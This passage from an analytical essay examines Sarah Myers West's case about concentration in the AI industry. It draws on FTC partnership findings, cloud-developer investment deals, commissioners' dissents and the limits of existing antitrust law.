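Company documents that the FTC later obtained support this part of the case. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, the FTC's 2025 staff report on them, quotes one cloud company as writing that the quality of AI results was "mostly constrained" by the computing resources available for training. Another company wrote that progress at the largest scale depended mainly on money and computing, but also strongly on talent. The report also quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, who said in April 2024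 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion and that he expected $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. The documents are better evidence than his forecast, because he was speaking in public and had investors to persuade.

Cheap and open models are the main reason to doubt this premise in 2026. Anyone can download an "open-weight" model, whose developer has published the numbers that determine its output. The best of these, many of them Chinese, are some months behind the leading closed models, and the price of using a model of a given ability has dropped steeply. A business that only wants to use AI can choose among many suppliers, so it depends much less on the largest American companies than West's argument might suggest.

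But the argument is mostly about who can build a leading model, and the cost of doing that has risen, even though last year's capabilities can get cheaper. Somebody also has to pay to train each open model, and can decide not to release the next one. Vipra and Myers West made a similar point in 2023, writing that most open-source developers were adapting models that others had trained with Big Tech's resources, and still needed cloud companies' computers to run them.

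West underestimated how many companies would try to train their own strong models. In October 2023, she told competition authorities in *AI Now Managing Director Sarah Myers West Gives Remarks* (Myers West, 2023) that innovation could really happen only "at the edges", by adapting big firms' models. Well-funded Chinese companies have since trained strong models of their own. The list of companies able to do this is still short, but longer and less American than the one West gave.

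### Who controls it

In the same speech, West said the industry was heavily concentrated at every layer. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out the computing power. Google, Amazon and Meta hold huge datasets, and the same large firms, sometimes through partners, train the main models.

Software makes it harder to switch chip suppliers. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, works only with Nvidia's chips, so a developer who switches to another brand has to rewrite the code that interacts with the hardware. Amazon and Google rent out their own AI chips through their clouds but do not sell them, so a developer who relies on those chips would have to change both chip and cloud to leave.

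By 2024 the heads of the EU, UK and US competition authorities shared the concern. According to the news site The Decoder, they jointly warned that a few companies could gain control of chips, computing power and data. West went further, describing the market as already concentrated in this way.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the industry was plainly competitive. It noted that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority had itself counted 120 new AI models within months, including Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemini. Those two examples support West's case more than Cato's, because Google owns one of the models and has invested in the developer of the other. A count of models doesn't show how many independent companies can afford to train one. Joseph Coniglio of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, made a similar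 argument to a House subcommittee and saw no reason "at this time" for heavy intervention (Coniglio 2025, *Testimony Before the House Judiciary Committee Regarding Artificial Intelligence Trends in Innovation*).

A better objection, drawn from West's own evidence, is that stopping large companies from expanding into neighbouring layers might protect Nvidia from the rivals best able to challenge it. The companies that dominate each layer are trying to weaken one another. Google, Amazon and Microsoft design chips partly to depend less on Nvidia, and Nvidia was reportedly giving two small cloud companies, CoreWeave and Lambda Labs, early access to its newest chips. Vipra and Myers West listed this favouritism as possibly anti-competitive, but it also helped the two newcomers compete with the three cloud giants.

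West's claims that these companies are entrenched and that they are racing recklessly are also in some tension. She borrows the term "toxic competition" from the antitrust scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke for competition that leaves customers worse off, such as a rush to release AI products without proper testing. The two claims are compatible if a few giants compete fiercely with each other while outsiders cannot get in. If so, more competitors might make the race worse. Vipra and West expected that separating AI from cloud computing would reduce the pressure to be first, but they did not explain why an independent AI company would hurry less.

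### Investments in AI start-ups

A start-up that cannot afford enough computing power can get it from a cloud company in exchange for a stake in the business or a promise to use no other cloud. Vipra and Myers West pointed to Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and warned that cloud companies have a reason to keep scarce chips for their own models and for start-ups they have invested in. Most of their evidence about these deals came from press reports. The FTC obtained much better evidence during 2024, after using Section 6(b) in January to demand information from the five companies behind the largest partnerships.

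| Partnership | Publicly reported investment | Developer's reported commitment to buy cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, before a later deal |
| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The right-hand column shows what FTC staff called "circular spending," in which the investor gets back a large part of its investment as cloud revenue. One cloud company reasoned that it had little to lose, since it could resell the equipment or keep it for its own use if its partner ran out of money.

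Some of the terms gave the cloud companies more than revenue. At least one agreement effectively stopped the developer from releasing a new model through its own service before the model was on its partner's cloud. One cloud company regarded its partnership as a "bridge" to becoming a serious model developer. In one document, executives at one company agreed that it made no sense to pay twice for generative AI when they already had a stake in a developer. This document is the most direct support for West's worry, because it suggests that an investment can take the place of a competing model.

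The study also covers the supply of chips. In 2023 one of the cloud companies wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing power but could not sign long contracts. Switching cloud providers can be slow too. OpenAI's public code suggests that it was still moving to Microsoft's systems 17 months after their 2019 deal.

The developers, however, got discounted computing and access to the cloud companies' customers. Anthropic took money from two rival clouds, which should have given it some bargaining power. Amazon and Google reportedly hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft gave up its observer's seat on OpenAI's board in 2024. The UK authority investigated both of Anthropic's partnerships and closed the cases. FTC staff wrote that they had not analysed the effect on competition, which would have required evidence from other companies.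 Khan went further than her staff in the FTC's press release, saying the report showed how such partnerships "can create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of what they need.

All five commissioners voted to release the report, but the two Republicans dissented from its fifth section, on "areas to watch". Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called that section speculation and advised readers to skip it. He argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, agreed, but also wrote that the report "leaves no doubt" that Google, Amazon and Microsoft play significant roles in shaping AI markets.

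Ferguson agrees with West more than his dissent suggests. He wanted the FTC to prevent the largest companies from controlling AI innovators to protect themselves from competition. But he saw AI as possibly the greatest challenge yet to those companies' dominance, and feared that hasty regulation would stifle its development or drive it abroad. West thinks waiting is more dangerous, because authorities have found it very hard to undo a technology company's dominance once it is established. The study cannot settle this disagreement, because it shows that the investments gave cloud companies influence and guaranteed business, but not that AI customers or rival developers ended up worse off.

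In 2024 West began to stress a different kind of dependence. On Bloomberg Intelligence's *Artificial Intelligence’s Antitrust Concerns*, a podcast recorded that July, she said the large firms also control "crucial paths to market". She said the French start-up Mistral, for example, had made a deal with Microsoft because new companies need help reaching customers. Her explanation is plausible for a start-up that sells to businesses, but it fits consumer chatbots less well. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* reported in early 2026 that Anthropic was gaining over a million users a day.

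### Whether existing law is enough

Vipra and Myers West suggested several ways for the FTC to act under its existing powers:

- It could explore "structural interventions" against the largest cloud companies, such as separating their cloud business from their AI products.
- It could challenge restrictive licences and the bundling of one product with another. Microsoft, for example, had reportedly threatened search engines that license Bing's results with high fees if they built their own versions of ChatGPT.
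- It could look at deals that seem designed to avoid the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which makes companies report large mergers in advance. They thought Microsoft's unusual arrangement with OpenAI might be one.
- It could clarify whether a cloud company may train AI on its customers' data. They cited a 2023 case over children's recordings from Amazon's Alexa, in which the FTC rejected product improvement as a reason to keep data the company should not have had.

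The most ambitious of these proposals is also the hardest to carry out under existing law. American antitrust law does not forbid a company to be large or to own several layers of an industry. To break up a company, an agency normally has to prove in court that the company violated the law, which takes years. Vipra and West's examples were leads for an investigation, and they worded them tentatively, with "may" and "could". Their best example of early action was the FTC's challenge to Nvidia's proposed purchase of Arm. An agency can try to stop a merger before it happens, but it has no similar chance to act when a company builds its own chips or models.

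In her written answers to the Senate, *Questions from Senator Tillis for Sarah Myers West* (Myers West, 2023), West said that "we need to strengthen our regulatory toolkit" to deal with dominant platforms. On the Bloomberg Intelligence podcast she praised enforcers but described them as playing "whack a mole after the fact" with companies that set aside money for fines. She also called for a federal privacy law and better protection for whistleblowers. An essay that AI Now published, *Aggressively weaponizing scaled assets to lock in absolute advantage*, describes how lawyers keep AI deals outside merger rules, for instance by arranging for a company to take a share of a start-up's profits instead of its stock, or to hire its team.

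This is the weakest of the four premises if it means that current law is sufficient. West's more modest claim, that authorities should start with the laws they have, is easier to defend.

### What West already believed

West was interested in who profits from data before she joined the FTC. Her academic article "Data Capitalism", first published in 2017, traced online tracking to the search for new business models after the dot-com crash. She argued that once data becomes a commodity, power shifts towards those who can collect and interpret it. She was using the term "commercial surveillance" five years before the FTC put it in the title of its notice.

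She drew on the same history on the 2024 podcast, where she explained modern AI as an outgrowth of the data and computing systems that companies such as Google and Amazon had built over two decades. Two of her premises, about what AI needs and who controls it, therefore extend a view she had held for years. Her colleagues had been developing similar views. Nine days before the FTC announced their appointments, Whittaker published "The Steep Cost of Capture", about academic AI's dependence on corporate resources. Vipra and Myers West later cited it.

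West's earlier work was not about antitrust enforcement, however. She used historical and ethnographic methods, and in 2020, according to The Radical AI Podcast's *Racism and Sexism in AI Technology?*, she was studying gender and the politics of diversity in technology. The cloud submission, by contrast, discusses merger thresholds and product bundling, and recommends specific steps to a specific agency. It also cites two of Khan's law review articles, a comment on the Arm case by Holly Vedova, who ran the FTC's antitrust bureau, and a post by Michael Atleson, main author of the online harms report that thanked West.

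The simplest explanation for the change is that West learned about enforcement at the FTC, but she could have written much the same submission without ever working for the government. She spent about a year among enforcement staff, and the new material is the kind she would have met there. However, the laws, cases and FTC statements that the submission cites were all public, and Vipra led the research. Another possible cause is the release of ChatGPT in West's last month at the agency, which would have turned any scholar of the technology industry towards the cost of large models.

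Khan may also have hired West because they already agreed. Khan had been writing about gatekeepers since before she became chair, and AI Now's researchers had similar concerns about the largest technology companies. That would explain why West's later work sounds so much like Khan's, even if working at the agency didn't change West's mind. But Khan said she made such appointments because the FTC lacked technical expertise, and West's publications offered knowledge of the industry rather than a ready-made antitrust theory.

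West came closest to addressing the question when she and Kak said that their time at the FTC had helped to clarify the work ahead. That fits theview that she brought her diagnosis of the problem with her and learned more at the FTC about what to do, which is probably right. The agency most likely influenced her choice of remedies and her sense of whom to address, though nobody can separate its influence from that of Vipra, Khan's published work and the arrival of ChatGPT.

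West has kept making the case. In *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) argued that campaigners against corporate consolidation and "tech oligarchy" would lose if they did not take on the AI industry. In February 2026 Anthropic loosened its safety pledge. West explained that under the original pledge, if the company believed its models had outgrown its ability to control them, it "would stop building them" (AI Now Institute, *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*). Anthropic's defence, as the Center for AI Safety summarised it, was that other developers would carry on regardless and it would fall behind. This looks like the toxic competition West had warned about, but no cloud provider owns Anthropic, so separating AI from the cloud might not have prevented it. In May, commenting on the court battle between Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, West said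 that technology executives' claims to be the only people fit to run AI reminded her of "manifest-destiny language", according to the AI Now Institute.
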